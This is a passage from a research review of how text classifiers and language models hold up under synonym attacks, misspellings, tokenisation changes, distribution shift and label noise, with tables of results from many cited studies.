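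Candidates from word vectors and from BERT contained even fewer listed synonyms. Among 30 candidates from the vectors that TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense and 1.55 were forms of the same word. The other 27 or so had no such relation to the original word in WordNet. Some of these may still be acceptable substitutes, since WordNet does not list every one, but Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge them. Even so, the lists need careful filtering.

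The filters were weak. Chiang and Lee tested whether similarity between word vectors could separate synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Word-vector similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, worse than guessing, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than most true synonyms are. The sentence encoder barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms, since the two versions of a sentence share nearly all their words.

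This also weakens the case for Morris and colleagues' improved attack. Their strict word threshold favours changes of form over real synonyms, and they relied on the grammar checker to reject the ungrammatical ones. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into correct news items, the same checker reported an average of 0.97 errors. The strict attack's perfect grammar score therefore shows only that the checker found no errors. Some of the attack's successes probably come from broken verb forms, which expose a real weakness in the classifier but have little to do with synonyms.

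### Examples that people checked

A direct way to settle which failures are real is to have people label every altered text and discard those whose label has become doubtful. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did this for five GLUE tasks and 14 kinds of attack, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack. They generated examples against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, and filtered them in two stages:

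1. A program kept only the examples that fooled all three targets. It also dropped word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed.
2. Five trained crowd workers labelled each remaining example. It survived if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label.

About 90% of the examples failed the filtering. TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0% on the sentiment task and from 61.5% to 1.6% on MultiNLI. Automated filtering removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they didn't fool the other models or changed too many words. Of the examples that people then reviewed, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed on the label, and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a new one. This breakdown contradicts the paper's abstract, which attributes the whole 90% to changed meanings and confused annotators.

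So between 30% and 50% of the examples that reached the workers kept a clear and unchanged label. That is far above Hauser and colleagues' 1% to 4%, partly because the workers judged the label and not the exact meaning, and partly because the program had already removed the most heavily altered texts. It is well below the 92% that Jin and colleagues reported for film reviews. The requirement to fool three models may have lowered the figure, because when a substitution changes a text's correct label, good models will all tend to predict the new label and be counted as fooled.

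After filtering, the benchmark contained 4,978 test examples. These include typing errors, changes to whole sentences and examples that people wrote, so the table also gives accuracy separately for those produced by the two word-substitution attacks. ELECTRA, like DeBERTaV3, is an encoder trained to detect replaced tokens.

| Model (large versions) | GLUE | Adversarial GLUE | TextFooler examples | BERT-Attack examples |
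|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 48.0 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 68.0 |

Every word-substitution example entered the benchmark because it had fooled another BERT and two RoBERTa systems, so a newly trained BERT is almost certain to score low. Its low score therefore does not mean that BERT gets most reworded sentences wrong. Errors by models that were not used in the attacks are more informative. DeBERTa still got about a third of the substitution examples wrong. ELECTRA did worse than RoBERTa despite having the highest GLUE score of the four models, so a high score on ordinary test data evidently does not guarantee stability under rewording.

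BERT did worse still, at 24.2%, on examples with irrelevant additions. Some of these repeat "and true is true" five times after an NLI hypothesis, and others insert a random web address. Eric Wallace and colleagues had developed a more deliberate version of this idea in 2019, the universal trigger. The attacker searches once for a short string of words that pushes a model towards a wrong answer on many inputs, and can then add that string to any new text, whereas TextFooler requires a new search for each input.

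The human checks show a smaller weakness than the first results suggested, and its size depends on the task. The evidence is strongest for long reviews. BERT-Attack changed about one word in 23 on IMDB, and people still labelled 85% of the altered reviews correctly, while BERT's accuracy was only 11.4%. The evidence is weaker for short texts, where one word can determine the whole opinion. Before filtering, the workers' agreement on TextFooler's altered sentiment sentences was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. With so little agreement on the correct label, the model's answers are weak evidence for or against its robustness.

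### Tests on Gemma and Flan-T5

Larger models might be expected to handle synonyms better. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, compared an LSTM, BERT and two sizes of Google's Gemma on detecting misinformation. This is a task with real opponents, because people whose posts get blocked have a reason to reword them. Their benchmark, BODEGA, avoids a fixed similarity threshold and scores each altered text by

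$$\text{BODEGA} = C \times S_{\text{meaning}} \times S_{\text{characters}}$$

$C$ is 1 if the prediction changed and 0 otherwise. $S_{\text{meaning}}$ comes from a network trained to compare the meanings of sentences, and $S_{\text{characters}}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as more letters change. An attack that changes the prediction with a meaning score of 0.72 and a character score of 0.95 gets 0.68, while a failed attack gets 0. A higher average means a more vulnerable model.

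The researchers ran eight attacks on each model. The table gives the score of the best attack when the aim was to make unreliable content pass as reliable.

| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

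Przybyła and colleagues report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT, a figure that comes from fact-checking alone (0.52 against 0.41). On partisan news, the larger Gemma was much harder to fool than BERT. When the attacker could aim for any change of label, it was also harder to fool on propaganda (0.44 against 0.50) and about as easy to fool on rumours. The results support the weaker conclusion that a model with at least 20 times as many weights is not reliably safer.

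The models differed in training as well as size. The researchers fine-tuned BERT in the usual way, but to save computation they trained Gemma with a method that updates only a small set of added weights at reduced numerical precision. The automatic meaning score also misses some invalid changes. The researchers read the 20 best-scoring examples for each task, all from BERT-Attack against the LSTM, and found that 17% had changed substantially in meaning. In one fact-checking example, the attack changed the year in a claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* was a 1986 film to 1987, which made the claim false. Long news articles kept their meaning better, because an altered word in one sentence left the rest of the argument intact.

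Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report a much starker contrast. On 100 inputs, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentiment from 48% to 3%, while neither RoBERTa nor Flan-T5, a Google model that generates text, lost any accuracy. With two possible labels, 48% is about what guessing would give, and Devlin and colleagues' BERT-base scored 93.5% on the same dataset. The classifier had apparently not learned the task, so the attack had little correct behaviour to disrupt.

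RoBERTa's perfect record is no more reliable. Gidatkar and colleagues tested it on question answering, a different task from BERT's, and the attack made only seven attempts because the model had already answered the other 13 questions wrongly. Elsewhere the paper gives RoBERTa's starting accuracy as 20% instead of 35%. Even if all seven attempts did fail, an attack that succeeds a third of the time would fail seven times in a row in about 6% of such tests. RoBERTa-large's errors on the human-checked examples in Adversarial GLUE are much stronger evidence, and they show that it can be fooled.

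## Misspellings and how text is split into tokens

The main objection to synonym attacks is that they can change a sentence's meaning, which typos rarely do. But a single wrong letter can cause BERT's tokenizer to split a familiar word into several tokens unrelated to it.

### One wrong letter, three tokens

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. If a word is missing from it, the tokeniser takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of the remainder, and so on. "Communicates" becomes "communicate" and "s", which does no harm. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, give an example of what a typo does:

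| Typed word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| nature | nature |
| natuee | nat, ue, e |

BERT has a well-trained vector for "nature", but the three fragments of the misspelled word are mostly unrelated to it. In the same sentence, "rathee" (for "rather") becomes "rat" and "hee". Some typos do less damage, such as "robustnesss" with an extra "s", which still contains the usual tokens "robust" and "ness".

ELMo's character encoder keeps "natuee" as one word with one vector. Filters that respond to "nat" or "atu" still respond, but half of the filters span seven characters, more than the whole word, so the vector changes.

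In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested BERT-large and ELMo on data with random letter edits.

| Task | BERT: clean / letter inserted / letter replaced | ELMo: clean / letter inserted / letter replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Question type | 90.4 / 77.4 / 76.1 | 84.8 / 80.4 / 74.7 |
| Sentiment | 92.2 / 77.1 / 75.5 | 87.6 / 79.7 / 76.2 |
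| Named entities | 92.6 / 83.6 / 81.4 | 90.2 / 83.0 / 80.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 82.5 / 72.9 / 73.0 | 80.7 / 71.1 / 72.3 |

Inserting a letter lowered ELMo's score on question type by 4.4 points and BERT's by 13.0, but on sentence similarity both scores fell by 9.6 points. The two networks also differ in many ways besides their input.

In *CharacterBERT*, El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020) made a closer comparison by putting ELMo's character encoder into BERT and training this version and the original under the same conditions. CharacterBERT scored about 5 F1 points above BERT when 40% of the test tokens were misspelled, but less than 1 point above it on clean text. It took about twice as long as BERT to pretrain.

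### Random typos and chosen ones

How much a typo lowers BERT's accuracy depends heavily on which word contains it. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) ranked the words in film-review sentences by the gradient of BERT's error, which indicates how strongly a small change to a word's vector would affect the prediction. They then added keyboard typos to different words and measured accuracy.

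| Typos per sentence | In the most influential words | In random words | In the least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

Even the "random" column is harsher than ordinary typing errors, because the program chooses the word at random but then tries several typos in it and keeps the most harmful one. That probably explains the 39.3%, since text that was merely unreadable should push a two-label classifier towards 50%, not below it.

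Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. Typos in influential words hurt BERT most, but readers noticed a mistake in only about 19 of 100 sentences with five such typos. They noticed one in about 41 of 100 when the five typos were in the least influential words, which are often very common ones such as "the".

Kumar and colleagues replaced letters at random with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. BERT's F1 on IMDB reviews fell from 0.93 to 0.79 with 5% of characters replaced, and to 0.62 with 10%. Even at the 5% rate, nearly a quarter of five-letter words contain a typo (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%), and a 200-word review contains about 50 typos. However, the training data had the same noise, so BERT had a chance to adapt to it.

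Kumar and colleagues blame the tokeniser for BERT's trouble with misspellings, but in their own tests BERT did worse with a tokeniser that kept words whole. On sentence similarity with 5% noise, it scored 0.75 with its normal tokeniser and 0.59 with the whole-word one, which turned every misspelled word into the same "unknown" token. Splitting misspelled words into fragments was evidently better than replacing them all with that token. The comparison is weak evidence about other tokenisers in general, because BERT had not been pretrained with the alternative and did worse with it even on clean text.

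### The worst single edit, and a defence

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured how a sentiment classifier $C$ does against an attacker who can try every allowed misspelling:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbf{1}[C(s') = y]\Big]$$

Here $A(s)$ is the set of allowed misspellings of sentence $s$, and $y$ is the correct label. $R$ is a form of after-attack accuracy that counts a sentence as correct only if no allowed misspelling causes an error. The attacker may swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a letter from a neighbouring key. It may not change a word's first or last letter, common function words, or words of under four letters. For two-edit attacks, the program keeps the most damaging first edit and searches for a second. It does not try every pair, so the worst-case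 accuracy could be lower.

| Sentiment model | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| LSTM with whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| LSTM with characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| BERT behind a word recogniser | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Misspelling "beautiful" as "beuatiful" caused the model to classify one favourable review as negative. Human readers could still recognise the original opinion in 48 of 50 misspelled reviews that the model had misclassified. These misclassifications are much clearer errors than most of those caused by synonym attacks.

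The whole-word LSTM lost the least accuracy of the three undefended models. It maps most misspellings of a word such as "beautiful" to the same unknown token, so an attacker has few distinct inputs to try. In BERT and the character LSTM, nearly every misspelling produces a different input, and one of them is likely to cause an error. Character input alone therefore doesn't protect a model, although the character LSTM was small and, unlike ELMo, had no pretraining.

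The defence is a separate network that tries to restore each word before BERT processes the sentence:

1. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them.
2. A two-way LSTM uses these representations to predict the intended word from a vocabulary of 10,000.
3. If it predicts "unknown", the system substitutes a neutral word, "a".

Ignoring the order of a word's inner letters gives "beuatiful" and "beautiful" the same representation, so swapping those letters has no effect and accuracy under swap attacks stays at 88.3%. It also merges pairs such as "form" and "from", but this is a small problem in English. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found only 1,372 words that merge this way among about 1.09 million distinct words in a British corpus. BERT picked the right word from context in 96.6% of sentences,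 though the rest of each sentence was spelled correctly.

A more accurate recogniser did not protect BERT better. When Pruthi and colleagues replaced the neutral word with a guess from a second, larger recogniser, the share of wrong words fell from 10.6% to 6.9%, but BERT's accuracy after one edit also fell, from 75.0% to 73.0%. They attribute this to sensitivity, which they define as the number of distinct outputs that a set of misspellings produces, divided by the number of misspellings. Sensitivity was 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word, so the attacker had more inputs to try with the second recogniser.

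The recogniser worked much better than adversarial training, which left accuracy at 47.0% after one edit. But it had been trained on the same four kinds of edits that the attacker used. On a paraphrase task, it also altered correctly spelled names and lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%. In a retest on several tasks, *CharBERT* (2020) reports only moderate gains from word recognition. Adding character information to BERT itself reduced the damage more.

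### Disguised phishing messages

Pretrained models did far better than older classifiers in a test of smishing, which is phishing by text message. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, trained five detectors on English and Swahili messages. They then disguised messages with deliberate misspellings, invisible characters and homoglyphs, which are characters from other alphabets that look like ordinary letters. A second attack changed the spacing and punctuation. Their measure is the share of the original F1 that a model loses:

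$$\mathrm{RDR} = \frac{F_{1,\text{clean}} - F_{1,\text{attacked}}}{F_{1,\text{clean}}}$$

For example, multilingual BERT fell from 0.943 to 0.800 under the heaviest character attack, so its loss is 0.143 / 0.943, or 15%.

| Model | Clean F1 | Loss, disguised characters | Loss, changed spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.941 | 95% | 89% |
| XGBoost | 0.895 | 99% | 91% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 0.897 | 49% | 72% |
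| Multilingual BERT | 0.943 | 15% | 32% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.957 | 23% | 35% |

The first two models count exact words and short phrases, so a disguised word contributes nothing to their decision. The researchers disguised messages generally for the first three models, but for the transformers they targeted the ten tokens that received the most attention. This difference probably makes the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is, because the general attack had lowered the transformers' performance by less than 3% in preliminary tests.

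The results are good evidence that pretrained transformers can cope better with disguised text, but they don't separate the effect of pretraining from differences in architecture and in how the models split words. The test set also had only about 71 malicious messages. Pruthi and colleagues found that a whole-word LSTM held up better than BERT. The difference is probably due to the attacks. Their attacker tried edits on the model until one worked, which is easier when the edits give the model many distinct inputs, whereas the smishing attacker did not test its messages on the detector.

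### Typos in larger models

Larger models still lose accuracy when a prompt contains typos. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. To imitate real typing, their program puts typos in longer words more often, uses each language's keyboard layout, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It does not alter numbers, so a typo cannot change the answer to a maths problem. They used typo rates of 0%, 10%, 40% and 70%, where 10% means one typo per ten words.

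Accuracy fell less on inference than on mathematical reasoning. At the 10% rate, the Qwen models' accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset, hardly changed. At 70%, even the mainly English OLMo models lost less than 10 points on it. On school maths problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to 27%. Scores for one model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, make the difference look less clear.

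| Typo rate | Inference (XNLI) | Reading questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.8 | 76.6 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 49.3 | 64.9 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 43.2 | 61.9 | 38.8 |

Gemma lost 12.6 points on inference and 15.0 on maths between the lowest and highest of these rates. Guessing scores 33.3% on inference and close to zero on maths, so Gemma lost 56% of its advantage over guessing on inference and 28% on maths. Inference may therefore seem robust partly because it has only three possible answers.

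Larger models lost less of their score to typos in two of the three model families. At the 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%, while the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores but did not make them more stable. At the 70% rate, Gemma's maths score was 38.8 with typos based on the keyboard layout and 12.0 with typos that ignored it, so tests with arbitrary letter changes can greatly exaggerate the effect of real typing errors.

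Commercial models of late 2025 had the same weakness. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report in *Brittlebench* that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%. They also tried other changes to words, such as merging them or adding spaces. The worst of these changes lowered scores on six multiple-choice tests by an average of 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5, compared with 7.1 to 9.4 for six open models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do.

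The problem also occurs in Korean. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong letters inside syllables lowered the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B more than missing spaces did.

### Following a typo through GPT-2

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside the network. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and ran them through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per token and the equivalent perplexity for the smallest GPT-2.

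| Change at a 5% rate | Negative log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 50 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 67 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 122 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 368 |

Typos raise the score far more than random tokens do, but the rates are not comparable because changing 5% of letters affects many more than 5% of words. The score also includes the misspelled tokens themselves, which are hard for any model to predict, so part of the increase comes from those tokens and not from misunderstanding the rest of the passage.

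Chan and colleagues also compared GPT-2's vectors at each layer for the clean and altered passages. The vectors were least similar after letter changes and typos. However, a typo usually adds tokens, so the fiftieth vector in the altered passage may belong to a different word than the fiftieth vector in the clean one. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate this misalignment from a real change in how GPT-2 represents the text.

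Replacing one token with another avoids the problem because the number of tokens stays the same. At the 5% rate, replacement tokens chosen to do harm raised GPT-2's negative log-likelihood to 5.38, while random ones at the same positions raised it to 4.81. Chosen replacements did more harm than random ones in all six models, so the attacker's advantage comes partly from the choice of token.

### Splitting the same text differently

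Researchers can separate the effect of the split from that of the wrong letter by leaving the text unchanged and altering only the tokens. A tokeniser normally turns "cat" into one token, but the same vocabulary also allows "c" and "at", or three single letters. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks using such unusual splits. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept.

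| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 62.0% |

None of the models had trained on these splits, yet Qwen kept over 90% of its performance when every word was split into single characters. OLMo lost much more, so an unfamiliar split can seriously reduce performance even when the spelling is correct. Splitting words into characters improved results on some tasks, such as counting letters, where Llama's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%.

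This tolerance develops during training. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) measured how far unusual splits and typos moved OLMo 2's internal vectors at successive stages of pretraining. For both kinds of change, the average shift shrank in every layer examined except the last, where it grew.

Instruction tuning greatly changed the output. Zheng and colleagues found that models with only pretraining answered character-level prompts in garbled text, such as "I aam glade tio hear", although the answers sometimes fitted the question. They propose that both pretrained and instruction-tuned models treat the odd tokens as misspellings, but a model trained only to continue text imitates them.

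For recent models, the wrong letter in a misspelled word probably does more harm than the change in how the word is split into tokens. Qwen2.5 lost about 9% of its performance when every word was broken up, while the Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues tested lost 5.6% on English text with only one typo for every ten words. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. The conclusion may not apply to BERT, since CharacterBERT's advantage on misspelled text suggests that splitting accounted for a real part of BERT's losses.

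## Test data from a different source than the training data

Distribution shift changes the source of the whole test set, rather than altering individual sentences as typos and synonym attacks do. In a 2020 comparison, pretrained transformers were usually more robust to such shifts than LSTMs. In later tests on text less similar to the training data, transformers' performance also fell substantially.

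### The generalisation gap and effective robustness

For a model $f$, the generalisation gap is

$$G(f) = A_{\text{same}}(f) - A_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

where $A_{\text{same}}$ is accuracy on ordinary test data and $A_{\text{shifted}}$ is accuracy on shifted data.

A model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. A classifier that labels every review "positive" scores 50% on any balanced dataset, so its gap between two such datasets is zero. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a less extreme example, in which one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second model has the larger gap, 14 points compared with 5, but is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

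Ranking models by shifted accuracy alone has the opposite fault, because a model that is better on ordinary data is usually better on shifted data too. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with others of the same ordinary accuracy. They fit a curve $\beta$ through the results of many standard models, which predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, and define effective robustness as

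$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{same}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose the curve predicts 70% on shifted data for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 79% for a model with 90%. The model that fell from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +5 points, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% has one of −3 points.

This measure can also be misleading, because a training method may raise $\rho$ while making the model less accurate on both kinds of data. On one test with video frames, image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than comparable networks trained normally. A useful method must improve both effective robustness and shifted accuracy.

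### Seven datasets and thirteen models

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) made the test data differ from the training data by pairing similar datasets or splitting one dataset by source or topic.

| Dataset | Task | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDB | Film-review sentiment | Short reviews by critics and full-length reviews by ordinary viewers |
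| Yelp | Restaurant-review sentiment | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants |
| Amazon | Star rating of a product, 1 to 5 | Five categories of clothing and two of entertainment |
| STS-B | Sentence similarity | Two sources of captions, and two of news |
| ReCoRD | Reading comprehension | CNN and Daily Mail articles |
| MultiNLI | Inference | Telephone conversations, letters and face-to-face conversations |

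They tested thirteen models. One only counted words. Six used word2vec or GloVe vectors, which were averaged or passed to an LSTM or a convolutional network. Another was a question-answering network with GloVe vectors. The other five were pretrained transformers: BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a BERT variant with fewer parameters) and DistilBERT.

The table gives some of the scores on ordinary and shifted data. The sentence similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, and the sentiment scores are accuracies.

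| Training data, then shifted test data | LSTM with GloVe | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, video captions | 79.8 to 43.1 | 91.8 to 89.5 | 92.8 to 90.5 | 94.2 to 94.3 |
| News headlines, news paraphrases | 69.9 to 25.4 | 87.0 to 69.9 | 88.3 to 63.6 | 91.3 to 75.5 |
| SST-2, IMDB | 87.4 to 82.1 | 91.9 to 87.5 | 93.6 to 88.3 | 95.6 to 92.8 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 91.3 to 79.9 | 91.8 to 87.6 | 92.9 to 88.6 | 94.3 to 91.0 |

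Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise the change from image captions to video captions, where an LSTM "declined by over 35%" while RoBERTa improved slightly. In their table, the LSTM lost 37 correlation points, or 46% of its original score. But this pair is unusually favourable to RoBERTa, which lost 15.8 points when the test changed from headlines to news paraphrases. The LSTM was also at a disadvantage on this task because it turned each sentence into a separate vector and compared the two vectors, whereas a transformer can relate the words of one sentence directly to those of the other.

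Training on IMDB and testing on SST-2 gives better evidence for pretraining. The LSTM and BERT-base were only half a point apart on IMDB, but BERT-base was 7.7 points more accurate on SST-2, so higher accuracy on the training source can't explain its advantage there. When the models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB, BERT-base lost 4.4 points and a convolutional network with GloVe vectors lost 3.8. Comparing only these drops would be misleading, because BERT-base was more than six points more accurate on both datasets.

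Some shifts hardly affected any model. BERT-base, trained on MultiNLI's telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues give no MultiNLI results for older networks, so these scores don't show whether pretraining made BERT stable. The shift is also mild, like the one in MultiNLI's mismatched test set. On Yelp, the LSTM with GloVe vectors was about as stable as BERT when trained on reviews of American restaurants. On the Amazon data, BERT did well across related kinds of clothing but did poorly on a more demanding shift, when it was trained on baby clothes and tested on music.

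A gap can also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two test sets. On ReCoRD, BERT-base lost 6.6 points when it was trained on CNN articles and tested on the Daily Mail, but gained 3.6 points in the other direction, so the Daily Mail questions are evidently harder. Comparing models on the same test set removes this effect. On the Daily Mail questions, BERT-base scored 48.2% after training on Daily Mail articles and 46.7% after training on CNN articles, a loss of only 1.5 points. The older question-answering network lost 1.1 points in the same comparison. Pretraining raised scores on ReCoRD a great deal, but the loss from changing source was already small without it.

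### Model size, distillation and varied text

Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps. BERT-large scored higher than BERT-base on headlines but 6.3 points lower on news paraphrases.

Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one, sometimes reduced robustness. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points when the test data changed from CNN to the Daily Mail, 3.6 more than BERT-base. On MultiNLI, it lost 1.9 points when the test data changed from telephone conversations to letters, while BERT-base gained 0.9. On Yelp, however, DistilBERT's accuracy rose by about two points when the test data changed from reviews of American restaurants to reviews of the other three cuisines.

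RoBERTa's performance usually dropped less than BERT-large's, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that its larger and more varied pretraining text helped. This is plausible, but RoBERTa was also trained on far more sequences and without next-sentence prediction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text. The amount of text also can't fully explain the advantage of pretrained transformers, because BERT's pretraining corpus had about 3 billion tokens, far fewer than the roughly 840 billion in GloVe's.

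### Recognising unfamiliar text by confidence

A model that cannot handle a text could still be useful if it recognised the problem and passed the text to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2. They gave each text $x$ an anomaly score

$$a(x) = -\max_y p(y \mid x)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$. A classifier that gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 produces a score of −0.99, and one that is undecided produces −0.5. The higher the score, the less familiar the text should be.

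The detectors were scored by their false-alarm rate at 95% recall, which is the share of ordinary texts they wrongly flag when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar texts. Suppose a detector flags every text with a confidence below 0.98, and this catches 19 of 20 unfamiliar texts. If it also flags 33 of 100 ordinary film reviews, the false-alarm rate is 33%. A detector that assigned scores at random would have a rate of about 95%.

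The unfamiliar texts came from five datasets, including newsgroup posts about subjects such as motorcycles and space.

| Model | False alarms, newsgroup posts | False alarms, image captions | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100% | 61% | 88% |
| LSTM with GloVe | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 71% | 63% | 63% |
| DistilBERT | 39% | 37% | 43% |
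| BERT-base | 35% | 22% | 33% |
| BERT-large | 29% | 23% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 22% | 61% | 43% |

The older models often assigned higher confidence to newsgroup posts than to film reviews. Pretrained models did much better, but even BERT-large would wrongly flag nearly a third of ordinary reviews as unfamiliar, although most of the unfamiliar texts in the test were not reviews.

RoBERTa had more false alarms than BERT, although it was more accurate on shifted data. On image captions, its false alarm rate was higher than the 52% of a model that averaged GloVe vectors. This is probably because RoBERTa classified a few captions with great confidence, and catching 95% of the texts requires a confidence threshold high enough to include them. Hendrycks and colleagues also calculated the probability that an unfamiliar text gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one, which was almost the same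 for RoBERTa (88.7%) and BERT-large (88.4%).

Detecting text that comes from a different source than the training data remains difficult. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) tested eight methods and found none sensitive enough to catch every kind of shift. The methods found it especially hard to detect changes in a text's background features, such as its genre, and familiar sentences with their words shuffled. In *AP-OOD* (2026), a standard method that measures distances between a network's internal vectors had an average false-alarm rate of 80% across eight text sources, from 38% for text about information technology to 99% for one set of news. Image classifiers have the same problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that confidence scores gave false-alarm rates of 77%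 for a common image network and 56% for a much larger one on the same test.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral's *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022) seems to contradict the 2020 study. They trained ten of the same kinds of model on SST-2 and IMDB after randomly switching some of the training labels between positive and negative.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained on correct labels and tested on data from a different source, whereas Mishra and colleagues kept the source the same and corrupted the training labels. A model that generalises well from film reviews to tweets could still learn errors from mislabelled reviews.

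Mishra and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the change in the share of wrong labels by the change in accuracy, then averaging over several noise levels. When 30% of labels were wrong, the accuracy of an LSTM with word2vec vectors fell from 86.3% to 82.9%, a ratio of 30 / 3.3, or about 9. BERT-base's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.4%, a ratio of 30 / 11.0, or about 2.7.

The paper gives two sets of accuracies, one described as maximum values, but does not explain the difference. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy with correct labels and then with 30% of labels switched.

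| Model | Maximum accuracies | Other accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word2vec vectors | 80.8 to 80.5 | 79.0 to 75.4 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 86.3 to 82.9 | 86.3 to 82.9 |
| BERT-base | 91.4 to 80.4 | 91.4 to 80.4 |
| BERT-large | 93.7 to 88.0 | 92.7 to 72.5 |
| RoBERTa | 94.9 to 88.7 | 94.3 to 69.8 |

In both sets, the transformers lost more accuracy than the LSTM, but by the maximum figures BERT-large and RoBERTa were still at least five points ahead of it after the damage. The robustness measure doesn't reflect this lead, because the model that changes least gets the best score. The average of word2vec vectors lost only 0.2 points and scores about 130 at this noise level, though it is the least accurate model in the table on clean data. Older models didn't score better in general, since convolutional networks did worse than transformers on the same measure.

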